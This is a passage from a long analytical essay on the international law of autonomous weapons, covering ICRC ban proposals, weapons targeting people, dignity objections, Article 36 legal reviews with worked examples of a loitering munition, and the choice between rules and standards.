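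The ICRC judges a weapon's speed by its context. If a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, and another feasible weapon would let a person prevent civilian harm, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use the other one. But there may be no slower alternative for stopping an incoming missile.

The ICRC makes a more sweeping argument about swarms. It says that nobody can know with certainty how a complex swarm will perform, and that predictions must rest on probability distributions tied to the inputs people anticipate. It concludes that a commander could hardly foresee the effects well enough, and that swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But predictions about an artillery shell also rest on a probability distribution, so the objection depends on whether anyone has measured the swarm's distribution and whether the enemy can change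 it. The ICRC cites no case of an armed swarm behaving unpredictably, so its argument rests on reasoning about how such systems would work. That reasoning is convincing for large swarms that face other autonomous systems, but six linked munitions with one warhead each, searching an empty stretch of sea for a warship, would be much easier to contain.

### The Red Cross case for a ban

In the December 2025 version of its position paper, the ICRC asks states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. According to Al-Monitor (2026), an ICRC representative stressed in August 2026 that the organization did not want to ban all autonomous weapons, but called unpredictable weapons one of the two most unacceptable categories.

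The argument starts from the aiming and effects tests for indiscriminate weapons. To meet them, users have to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which requires knowing how its sensors work, what its target profile contains, and how it might err or malfunction in the circumstances of use. If the weapon is opaque, the state's legal reviewers, the commander, or both may lack this knowledge. Learning and swarming add to the problem because the weapon's behaviour may no longer match what anyone examined.

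The ICRC thinks that existing law already prohibits many of these weapons and that careful legal reviews should exclude them. It wants a treaty anyway, because states disagree about what the law requires and a specific prohibition would be clearer.

One reply is that unpredictability comes in degrees, as does "reasonable certainty", the standard that Boulanin and colleagues also use. According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a weapon becomes more predictable as its users control the context and come to understand the weapon and its environment. On this view, a weapon can be too unpredictable for particular uses, but there is no class of unpredictable weapons to ban.

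The ICRC partly concedes this in its definition, which covers weapons that are unpredictable either because of their design or because of "the circumstances and manner of use". A munition with sound software could then fall under the prohibition over a crowded city but not at sea. The part about use is worded as a ban, but applying it requires assessing the context. Only the part about design would forbid a weapon everywhere.

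But differences of degree don't make a ban impossible. Many useful laws draw a line on a continuous scale, and states have set numerical limits for cluster munitions. The reply is also weaker for a weapon that can learn to widen its own targeting in use, because its unpredictability seems to be unmeasured rather than just high. If a weapon doesn't change in use, its measured error rate can be compared with another weapon's. The learning weapon has no current error rate, only the worst case that its fuel and ammunition allow.

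The claim that a weapon must be explainable as well as predictable is more doubtful. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do. A frozen recogniser might likewise pass 30,000 representative trials although nobody could explain its individual decisions, and it might make fewer mistakes than a simpler one that engineers fully understand. Read strictly, the ICRC's proposal would ban the better recogniser. The ICRC could answer that an enemy, unlike a disease, can study the trials and change the conditions, and that an explanation helps people foresee failures in conditions the tests did not cover. This is a good argument for demanding more explanation as conditions become less familiar, but a weaker one where the tests closely match the intended use.

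### Permanent limits and limits of present systems

The best-known statement by an AI developer on whether its systems are ready for autonomous weapons came out of a dispute between Anthropic, an American AI company, and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). The department wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their systems. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, refused on the company's behalf. He wrote that today's frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons may prove critical for national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable.

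His objection is therefore to present systems. He added that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not exist today, which again leaves open that somebody could build those safeguards.

Two days later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons as a red line, but the contract language it quotes rules this out only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also relies on its models running only on remote servers, because it says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This keeps the technology out of the weapon rather than controlling it there. It is a sensible barrier for a munition that must work without a radio link, but a weapon with a good link could in principle use a remote model,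 so much depends on the company's other safeguards.

Neither statement includes test results, and both companies were defending their positions in a commercial and political dispute. The statements are useful evidence of what developers will publicly vouch for, but they reveal little about specialised recognisers or about naval guns, which do not use frontier models. Neither company claimed in its statement that autonomous weapons will always be beyond control.

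The evidence on radar and camouflage also concerns present systems, and developers may well fix many of these failures. A categorical limit based only on poor recognition would lose its justification as recognition improved. The ICRC's proposal partly avoids this problem, because its ban would no longer cover a weapon once users could understand and predict it.

Better recognition will not remove other limits. If trials are the only evidence, testers will need about 30,000 without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Simulation can make trials cheap, but somebody then has to establish that the simulation resembles the war. Mathematical proof or a better understanding of how networks work might eventually provide another kind of evidence, so this limit applies only to testing. Test results for one version of the software will still not establish how a later version behaves.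 Machines will probably get faster, but people will not think much faster than they do now.

The case for making weapons expire is the least dependent on how well they recognise targets, because a munition that identified enemy tanks perfectly would still attack one the day after a ceasefire.

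## Whether weapons that target people need a ban of their own

The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and also any autonomous weapon that targets people, however predictable it is. Under this proposal, a loitering munition that searches for tanks could remain lawful, but the same munition would be illegal if its target profile described a person on foot. The hardware might be identical in both cases, so the limit depends on what the weapon targets and not on its technology.

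The ICRC proposed its wording to the expert group in August 2026, as a new paragraph 35 bis. The paragraph would prohibit "in all circumstances" the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase close to the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". Because the ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way, an army could not avoid it by buying a general-purpose munition and loading a human profile later. The group left the ban out of the elements it adopted that September.

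States have restricted weapons by target before. *Targeting people* (2019), by the organisation Article 36, cites the ban on exploding bullets and the customary rule against using incendiary weapons on people. A ban on weapons that target people would not require states to agree on how predictable a weapon must be, and better technology would not make it obsolete. Its weakness is that compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector who took a munition apart might not learn which target profile an army would load in wartime. Armed forces do not yet rely on the weapons this ban would forbid, other than mines, so states could act early, as they did with blinding lasers.

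Campaigners for a ban on weapons that target people make two arguments, which they often merge. The first is that users cannot control these weapons well enough to obey the law. The second is that killing someone on the basis of a machine's classification violates that person's dignity, even if the classification is correct and the user has full control. The organisation Article 36 describes the first concern as targeting the wrong people and the second as "targeting people wrongly".

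### What a profile of a person leaves out

A soldier is a lawful target until she surrenders or her wounds leave her defenceless, but her uniform looks the same afterwards. According to the ICRC, a person's status can change within seconds, and sensors may detect very little of the change. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands may move much like one about to aim it. A wounded man may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get help. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because Belgium and France are among the states that treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to talk.

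Whether a civilian may lawfully be attacked can depend on his purpose. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps his protection from attack. If he steals them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the fighting and is a lawful target while he does so, though a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

Suppose a weapon recognises enemy uniforms without error, and an army releases it over a trench that holds 100 soldiers, 30 of them wounded or trying to surrender. All 100 match the target profile, so the weapon could attack the 30 even though the law protects them. Better recognition of uniforms would not prevent this, and neither would keeping civilians away. If an army used such weapons in swarms or on a large scale, the ICRC thinks it might also break the rule against denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis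 that there will be no survivors.

The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations. This claim covers only realistic situations, so contrived counterexamples do not refute it. But soldiers with rifles also pose a significant risk of violations.

### Whether soldiers would do better

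Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, cites decades of psychological research on how badly people make decisions under stress. He would let an army use an autonomous weapon only where it would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers do.

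Heller also denies that the law requires much insight into other people's minds. A soldier surrenders by doing something visible, such as raising his hands, and the law then protects him even if the enemy suspects a trick. A soldier who secretly wants to give up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target. Most civilians who join the fighting also do so through visible acts, such as shooting or carrying ammunition to the front line. Heller therefore regards recognising surrender as a form of object recognition. By contrast, Sparrow (2015) had argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that the signals vary between countries and military units, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention.

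Heller is right that the law goes by what people express. But some expressions are hard to read without context, as the disagreement over white flags shows, and an unconscious soldier expresses nothing. Heller accepts that people would sometimes do better than machines. In a case he discusses from Human Rights Watch, two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. If the guns look real and she shouts nothing that makes the game obvious, he thinks a soldier would be more likely than a machine to understand what is happening.

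His evidence that machines can recognise people's status is thin. He cites software that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, and a security product that recognises certain weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time about whether someone is carrying a rifle, and 10 of the 1,000 people in a street are carrying one. On average it will flag 9.5 armed people and 49.5 unarmed ones, so about five in six of those it flags will be unarmed. Article 36 (the organisation) points out that even carrying a real rifle is not enough to make someone a lawful target. A soldier who erred as often at first glance would do no better, but soldiers do not normally shoot everyone in a street who looks armed.

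Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that developers build and test autonomous systems on limited and sometimes inappropriate data. Another critic, Marta Bo, asks how anyone can compare machines with soldiers without good figures on human targeting errors. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either, or expose them to a realistic fear of death in training. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon.

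In that reply, he says that machines may not match soldiers in close fighting in dense cities for decades, if ever. He expects them to do well much sooner in the air and at sea. There they would mostly attack aircraft, ships and missiles, which the proposed ban would still allow. His own forecast therefore gives armies little reason to resist the ban in the near future, although it counts against making the ban permanent.

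### Sentry guns in closed zones

A sentry gun is a fixed gun with sensors that covers a piece of ground and, in autonomous mode, fires at people who enter it. Suppose an army fences off a border strip 200 metres wide, puts up warning signs and moves all civilians out. The gun cannot move, an officer can switch it off through a cable, and few people have an innocent reason to climb the fence. In this realistic setting, the officer has far more control than the user of a loitering munition.

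The organisation Article 36 calls such arrangements "work-arounds" and warns that they shift the burden of proof. The law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, but people in a closed zone may have to show that they are not targets. People who climb the fence may include refugees, or enemy soldiers on their way to surrender.

These replies show that the gun might kill somebody whom the law protects, but so might a guard with a rifle. A stronger objection is that there is little need for the gun to be autonomous. Someone sprinting across the strip at four metres a second takes 50 seconds, and someone walking takes more than two minutes. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would cross it in less than one second. A guard at a screen therefore has some time to look, call out a warning and decide whether to fire, and a gun that waits for her decision falls outside the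 ban. The ban would weaken the army's defence if hundreds of attackers came at once or if they cut the cable. The sentry gun is a serious counterexample to the claim that no realistic setting allows enough control, but it also suggests that border guards would lose fairly little under the ban.

The same gun would work on a prison wall or at a demonstration, where the argument that humans lack sufficient control over it is stronger. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) stresses that officers should try persuasion and negotiation first. A target profile cannot establish that every other method has failed. The ICRC also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. This risk is a reason to stop states from developing them, but it does not show that a careful army would lack control over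 them.

### Tanks, buses and the people inside them

The ICRC pairs its ban with a rule about objects, a new paragraph 36(b) bis that would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars make that contribution by their nature. Other objects make it only because of their location, their present use or the enemy's plans for them. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

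A commander has to judge whether targets are lawful when she activates the weapon. A tank that is a military objective at noon will almost certainly still be one at two o'clock. If the enemy requisitions a civilian bus to carry soldiers at noon, the bus is a lawful target during that journey, but by two o'clock it may be full of families and will still match the target profile. The ICRC warns similarly about utility trucks, which both soldiers and fleeing civilians may drive. The rule extends the argument about people to objects by excluding targets whose status can change while the weapon is searching.

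This restriction would limit some armies more than others. An army whose enemy travels mainly in pickup trucks could not use autonomous weapons against those vehicles, even in an empty desert. Context-dependent assessment might allow that use, but the ICRC's rule is easier to apply.

The argument from control helps explain why a ban on targeting people could still allow attacks on crewed vehicles. The distinction seems inconsistent, because a weapon could lawfully attack a tank and kill the soldier inside but could not target the same soldier after she climbed out. However, as Heller notes, a tank remains a lawful target even when it is carrying wounded soldiers, provided that the attack is proportionate. The commander therefore needs to know less about the people in a tank than about people on foot. Some risk remains, since a crew may signal surrender from the hatch, but the ICRC claims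 only that attacks on such objects carry a lower risk of hitting something protected.

### When the machine makes no mistakes

The dignity argument applies even to a weapon that never strikes the wrong person. Human Rights Watch objects to the process of killing because, it argues, a machine cannot understand the value of a life, feels no compassion that might restrain it, and reduces a person to data that match a pattern. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, likewise argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if machines become better than people at targeting and could save many lives (Heyns, 2017).

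If this argument is sound, it justifies a ban in every setting. But it does not show that people lack control over the weapon. Imagine a commander who knows exactly what her weapon will do, can stop it at any moment and sees it strike only lawful targets. The dignity objection still applies to her. Conversely, an erratic weapon that attacks unmanned radars may be out of control without killing anyone. The two objections can therefore come apart:

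| Use of an autonomous weapon | Is control in doubt? | Does the dignity objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles | No | No |
| An erratic weapon searches for unmanned radars | Yes | No |
| A flawless weapon hunts soldiers while its commander watches | No | Yes |
| A munition hunts people in a town for a day | Yes | Yes |

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, treats the objections about control and dignity as one. It argues that human control protects dignity because it lets people weigh ethical factors that nobody can quantify. That is true only if someone considers the particular people whom the weapon is about to kill. A commander who tests a weapon, confines it and stays ready to switch it off may have plenty of control without thinking about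 any of those people. In 2025, Human Rights Watch called for separate bans on autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on those that target people.

Heller's main reply is that the dignity objection applies to much of modern war. The people below are also nameless to a bomber crew at 25,000 feet. Armies have long fired barrages into areas without choosing individual targets. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range, with its crew aboard.

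The torpedo is a hard case for defenders of the dignity argument. If they object to killing people on the basis of a machine's classification, they should also oppose autonomous attacks on crewed tanks and submarines, which the ICRC would allow. If they object only to using a profile of a human being, they have to explain why attacking a soldier outside a tank violates her dignity but attacking the tank with her inside does not. The organisation Article 36 leans towards the broader view. It says many of its objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, but accepts that these weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody has yet defined.

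Defenders can answer that someone chose the bomber's target and was free to spare it. Article 36 similarly argues that people who decide on an attack may hold back even when a person fits the description of a lawful target. An autonomous weapon follows its instructions with nobody there to reconsider. Heller responds with McFarland's point that people made the decision beforehand, and adds that soldiers in a firefight rarely stop to reflect on the value of life. Autonomous weapons then seem to differ from a barrage only in degree. The comparison does not prove that autonomous killing is acceptable, since barrages may be objectionable too. But anyone who wants to ban only the autonomous weapon has to identify a difference between the two, and the chance to hold fire at the last moment is probably the best one.

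### The claim that better sensors would spare civilians

Heller stresses that the dignity argument would forbid armies to use machines against people even if the machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Heyns himself had suggested in 2013 that there might be an obligation to use machines that complied with the law better than people do. Robert Sparrow, who opposes these weapons, accepts that fewer civilian deaths would establish "a strong consequentialist case" for them. Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who values dignity more than preventing those deaths. But that person has to say how many additional civilian deaths would be too many, or that no number would be.

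The organisation Article 36 dismisses promises of this kind as "imaginary techno-fixes". That is a reasonable answer to a manufacturer who asks for trust, but it leaves open what should happen if the sensors do improve. Even if sensors become more accurate on average, their accuracy may still differ widely between groups. Human Rights Watch cites research on three commercial programs that guessed people's gender. Their error rates for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20% in one program and above 34% in the other two. These programs were not weapons, and developers may have fixed the fault since. Armies would still need to check for such errors before claiming that a sensor protects civilians.

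Armies can also use better sensors while leaving the choice of human targets to a person. That person could aim the weapon, and software could block the shot if it detected a child, a stretcher or raised hands. Paragraph 35 bis would not forbid this, because the person selects the target. The ban would lead to more civilian deaths mainly where an army launched a cruder attack instead, such as an artillery barrage, because nobody could choose the targets in time or the radio link had failed.

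## How an open-ended weapons review assesses human control

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty with over 170 parties, a state must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. Before fielding it, the state must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore find a weapon unlawful in all uses or only in certain uses, which the state must then rule out.

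### What states must review, and when

*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand 2006), written for the ICRC, applies the review duty to weapons of every type, the tactics and procedures for using them, ready-made weapons that a state buys, and weapons that a state modifies after approving them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan 2026) adds that a new way of using a weapon, such as releasing drones in swarms, needs its own review. It also counts sensors and software as part of a weapon system if an attack depends on them. Reviewers of a loitering munition must therefore examine its recognition software as well as its warhead.

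The duty to review a weapon begins while it is still a concept. Lawand recommends further reviews during development, before the state signs a production or purchase contract, and again if new evidence emerges about the weapon's performance. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another state.

The treaty does not specify who should review weapons. Some states use a committee and others a single official, who may consult engineers, doctors and military planners. In principle a commander in the field could review a weapon with a legal adviser, but Buchan thinks they would often lack the technical knowledge to review one that uses AI.

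Reviewers can ask for changes to a weapon or approve it on conditions, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. He would have the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only where it performs well.

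### Normal or expected use

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use. They do not have to foresee every misuse because, as the ICRC's commentary on the protocol notes, people can misuse almost any weapon.

Judging a weapon by its expected uses makes it easier to find that it fails in every setting. A state cannot justify an erratic munition by pointing out that it would be harmless for ten seconds over an empty sea if nobody expects to use it that way.

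But the practice also makes such a finding harder, because the state describes the use it expects. If an army says that it will use a munition only in open desert, reviewers will assess it there, and may treat later use over towns as possible misuse. Reviewers don't have to accept an implausible plan. Lawand writes that a weapon's legality depends partly on how an army is expected to use it on the battlefield, and given the record of cluster munitions, use in towns is foreseeable. Still, defence ministry officials may be reluctant to assume that their own army will ignore its instructions.

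### The 2017 proposal

By 2017, diplomats discussing autonomous weapons were treating national weapons reviews as a rival to a new legal obligation to keep weapons under human control. Supporters of relying on reviews thought the reviews made new rules unnecessary. The organisation Article 36 (2016) had already argued that national reviews were insufficient by themselves, and its 2017 discussion paper proposed combining the two approaches. A treaty would oblige states to ensure sufficient human control and would prohibit systems without it. National reviewers would apply that obligation to each weapon, using agreed guidance.

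The organisation wanted the obligation to be broad, so that it would still work for technologies that nobody has thought of yet. The detail would go into the guidance, which has four areas. They come from Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that treats technology as a tool for turning a user's intentions into outcomes. Under the 2017 proposal, reviewers would ask about:

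- the technology: whether the parts that identify, select and strike targets are predictable, reliable and transparent enough, including how they categorise targets;
- the user's information: whether the target profile is specific and well understood, what else might match it, whether the commander can know enough about the place and time of possible strikes, and whether the warhead's effects are appropriate given what she does not know;
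- timely judgement and intervention: how long the system operates, how many times it can strike, what it reports back, and whether a commander can deactivate it or change its settings;
- accountability: whether commanders remain responsible for what the system does, and whether somebody answers for its technical performance.

The guidance contains no numbers, and most of its questions ask whether something is "sufficient", so the organisation concedes that it draws no clear line. The paper says that some technology might fail "regardless of the wider operational structures", and it also mentions possible findings that certain configurations of technology are "always unacceptable".

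These remarks allow a categorical finding but do not specify when reviewers should make one. They do not identify any question that a weapon must pass regardless of the other answers. The wording does offer a clue, since reviewers are to consider whether the area and duration of an attack are, *or can be*, sufficiently constrained. An area that is too large but could be reduced is a fault in the plan, whereas changing the plan will not help if nobody could constrain the area.

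### How the tests interact

The organisation gives no formula for how much a broad target profile should shrink the area and time of a search, but the earlier calculation of wrongful engagements can supply one. Let *d* be the number of civilian vehicles that the weapon observes per km² per hour, and *m* the share of them that match its profile and that it would attack. If a state accepts at most *w* expected wrongful engagements per search, then:

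*area × hours ≤ w / (d × m)*

Suppose that the state accepts an expected 0.01 wrongful engagements per search, and that the weapon observes 20 civilian vehicles per km² per hour.

| Civilian vehicles that match the profile | Limit on area × time | Longest search of 2 km² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 km²-hours | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 km²-hours | 90 seconds |
| All | 0.0005 km²-hours | 0.9 seconds |

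If ten times as many civilian vehicles match the profile, the permitted search shrinks to a tenth. Reviewers can offset a broader profile with a smaller search only if they know roughly how broad the profile is. If they don't know, the only safe assumption is the last row, which rules out any practical search where there is civilian traffic.

### A search of 50 square kilometres

Suppose an army submits for review a loitering munition that searches for one model of enemy armoured vehicle. Its developers trained a neural network on infrared images and froze the software. The munition has one small warhead and a radio link through which an operator can cancel the attack, and it destroys itself after an hour. In tests on summer farmland, it observed 3,000 civilian vehicles and would have attacked none. The army plans to use it for an hour to search 50 km² of similar farmland, a circle with a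 radius of about 4 km.

Reviewers would start with the technology. Three thousand trials without an error support an error rate of no more than about 1 in 1,000. With the same traffic as before, the munition would observe 1,000 civilian vehicles in an hour. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 and the munition did not find a real target first, it would have a 63% chance of mistaking at least one of those vehicles for a target. That error rate is too high for this search, although it might be acceptable for a smaller one.

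The developers also cannot explain which features the network relies on. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Luck alone is unlikely over 3,000 varied trials, but the network might rely on features of summer farmland that are missing in winter. Reviewers could limit this risk by approving the munition only for conditions like those in the tests.

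Next, they would ask what else matches the target profile. An armoured ambulance built on the same hull might match it, and the law protects ambulances. Tests on cars and tractors do not show whether the munition would strike such an ambulance. An enemy might also disguise a school bus as a military transport, one of the tricks Buchan describes, and testers cannot try every disguise.

The commander's limited knowledge of the area is a more serious difficulty. Fifty square kilometres of farmland could contain several villages, and she cannot examine every place where the munition might strike. Families could also leave a village by road within an hour. Engineers can tell her how far the blast will reach, but not who will be within that range. The plan fails on these points only because of the area and the people in it. The same munition might well pass the review for use over an evacuated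 desert, if its developers had tested it there.

The single warhead helps with intervention because the munition can strike only once. The operator's power to cancel is less useful if she sees only the infrared image that caused the software's error. The army would also have to specify what the munition does when the link fails. Roff and Moyes recommend technology that degrades gracefully when something goes wrong, which here would mean holding fire.

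Accountability is mostly a matter of procedure. A named commander orders the launch, and a named official answers for the software and its tests. However, the explosion destroys the munition's own records, so investigators may be unable to find out why it selected that vehicle unless it transmitted its sensor data before striking.

Reviewers should therefore reject the plan, but they would not have to reject the munition.

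### The same munition over two square kilometres

Now suppose the army cuts the area to 2 km², a circle with a radius of 800 metres, but keeps the search time at one hour. The munition would observe 40 civilian vehicles, so the chance of at least one mistake would fall from 63% to about 4%, even though the recogniser's error rate is still 1 in 1,000.

The operator and staff could also have better information. A surveillance drone could watch the whole circle, and staff could check each farmhouse and look for ambulances before launch. During the search, the operator could compare the munition's image with the drone's, which would give her an independent basis for deciding whether to cancel.

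The hour-long search is still a problem. A car travelling at 60 km/h crosses the circle in about a minute and a half, so the commander's knowledge of this small area quickly goes out of date unless someone keeps watching. The search is also four times longer than the standard in the table allows. Reviewers could require the army to shorten it to 15 minutes, or to keep the full hour but close enough roads to cut traffic by three quarters. Approval would be reasonable with either condition and continuous surveillance. A change of plan or further testing could settle all the remaining doubts.

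### Software that updates in flight

Finally, suppose the munition searches the same 2 km² for 15 minutes, but its software now adjusts to what its sensors record. The organisation Article 36 says that software changes can fundamentally affect human control, and that machine learning could make a system's analysis unstable or uncertain.

Reviewers would first need to find out which part learns. If only the navigation did, the earlier answers would stand. We assume instead that the recogniser learns and can add new kinds of object to its own target profile.

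The 3,000 trials then cover only the version that the army launches. Testers could let many copies learn in different conditions and measure how far each one drifts. This would be useful evidence, but the enemy partly controls what the munition sees in battle and would have a strong reason to show it something the testers had not.

The failure no longer depends on context when reviewers ask what falls within the target profile, because they cannot describe a profile that does not exist yet. The army can choose a quieter field, a shorter search or a better-trained commander, but none of these would let anyone predict what the munition will treat as a target after ten minutes of learning. Reviewers would have to assume that it might attack any vehicle, and that assumption limits a search of 2 km² to 0.9 seconds.

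Some of the later questions still have good answers. The timer and the boundary do not learn, the munition can strike only once, and an operator can cancel the attack while the link works. Reviewers might still approve the munition for places with no civilians if these strengths can offset the weakness in the technology, but if each area of the review has its own minimum, the munition fails in every setting.

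Limiting a weapon to a smaller area can compensate for a broad target profile only if someone knows how broad the profile is. No one can know this for a munition that can widen its own profile without limit, so the better reading seems to be that the technology must meet a separate minimum, whatever the area. Such a munition is the clearest case for finding that a technology rules out sufficient human control in any setting.

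A treaty could settle the matter before any review. The ICRC has proposed a ban on unpredictable weapons, which would seem to cover the self-updating munition. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the proposed ban in August 2026. If it were adopted, reviewers would only have to establish that the munition was an unpredictable weapon.

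Updates between flights are more manageable, but they raise the question of when an updated weapon counts as new. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side has to update its software because its sensors no longer recognise them. Armies may want such updates within hours. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, whereas Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks to reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance.

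An update that enables a munition to attack tanks covered in tyres changes its target profile, so the update should count as material even if the code change is tiny. An army could prepare a standard set of tests that takes a few hours to run. Reviewers could then ask the same questions about each version before it flies, which they cannot do when the software changes in flight.

### Whether existing law already supplies these questions

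The organisation Article 36 argues that without a new obligation, there would be "no specific basis" for requiring reviewers to ask about human control. Reviewers apply the rules that already bind their state, and no general rule explicitly requires sufficient human control. Buchan's account of the standard partly supports this. He says that article 36 requires a legal assessment but does not require reviewers to apply ethical principles or government policy. Article 36 therefore does not oblige them to apply a national policy on human judgement or the non-binding elements that the expert group adopted in 2026.

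The organisation also fears that autonomy will stretch the terms of existing law, especially the word "attack". As Roff and Moyes point out, one attack can involve several strikes on several objects, and the law does not define how far apart the strikes may be or how long the attack may last. Suppose an army releases six munitions over 50 km² for an hour and calls this a single attack. One decision at launch would then cover six strikes, possibly kilometres apart. The army could say that a commander had judged the attack, although she knew very little about the site of any strike.

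Roff and Moyes therefore think that demanding compliance with the law is not enough. They want human control over each attack at the tactical level, so that a system could not move from one attack to the next without a person's order. But they admit that the practical limits of a single attack are still undefined, so the new obligation would need to define them too. The ICRC has a related worry that the trend towards looser limits on use could erode existing law.

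Those who think existing law suffices can reply that reviewers already have strong powers. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a proper review can stop an inherently unlawful weapon, or restrict one that cannot reliably comply with the law in some circumstances. According to Buchan, if experts cannot show that an AI weapon is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may have to confine it to defence, to stable environments or to constant human control. If none of these restrictions works, they can conclude that the army may not use the weapon. On this view, reviewers could already reject the self-updating munition.

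The Netherlands argued in 2017 that the standard of meaningful human control follows from existing law and practice, and gave this as part of its reason for having no separate rule. The organisation replied that states should make the principle explicit if autonomy threatens to erode established legal terms.

The claim that the questions have "no specific basis" seems too strong for many of them. In 2006, Lawand already told reviewers to examine the accuracy and reliability of a weapon's targeting mechanism, the area it covers, and whether its effects can be controlled in time and space. These factors overlap a good deal with the questions about technology and information. The claim is more convincing for transparency and accountability, which are not on her list. It is partly convincing for intervention. Attackers must do everything feasible to call off an unlawful attack, but an army might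 say this wasn't feasible because its munition had no radio.

The Martens clause might provide a further basis. It keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Lawand tells reviewers to consider it. Buchan accepts that the clause would severely constrain weapons that target people autonomously if it were a separate test, but he thinks state practice supports using it only to interpret other rules.

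The dispute matters most for a weapon that seems safe but nobody can stop or explain. Suppose a munition with frozen software passes 30,000 representative trials and searches 2 km² for 15 minutes, but has no radio link and uses an opaque target recogniser. Reviewers who apply existing law could well approve it for the tested conditions. Under the organisation's proposal, they might reject it because a commander could neither intervene nor learn how it categorised targets. People who value control mainly because it prevents unlawful harm will find little reason to reject this munition, while those who think a person must be able to stop an attack will see why the new obligation is needed.

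In June 2026, the ICRC said that existing law "does not provide all the answers" and that new rules would help developers avoid costly redesigns. New rules could also add costs for weapons that states already own. According to Lawand, a state should review an existing weapon again when it joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. A treaty requiring human control could therefore require new reviews of naval guns that have been in service for decades. The ICRC reported in 2017 that some states wanted to keep existing systems out of the discussion.

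## How lines are drawn when the review leaves them open

If a treaty requires sufficient human control but gives no figures, someone has to decide how much is sufficient. States can set a limit in advance, such as a ban on munitions that stay active for more than an hour, or they can let reviewers decide for each weapon. Lawyers call the first approach a rule, like a speed limit, and the second a standard, like a duty to drive safely.

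### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow, an American legal economist, made the best-known comparison in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He argued that the two differ in when the law gets its content, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. A rule takes more work to write because its drafters have to think through the cases it will cover, while a standard takes more work to apply because everyone who wants to obey or enforce it has to think the matter through again. Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 to apply, and a standard takes 10 to write and 4 to apply. The rule takes less total effort once it has been applied more than 30 times. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and similar from case to case, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

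Software weakens the case for using standards to review autonomous weapons. The case was stronger when armies adopted few new ones and these differed a good deal. One munition may go through dozens of software versions, and if each needs a fresh judgement, reviewers will apply the standard far more often.

Kaplow also pointed out that a standard becomes more like a rule as courts decide cases that bind later courts. This hardly happens with weapons reviews because states keep most of them secret, so each state usually has to work out for itself what "sufficient" means.

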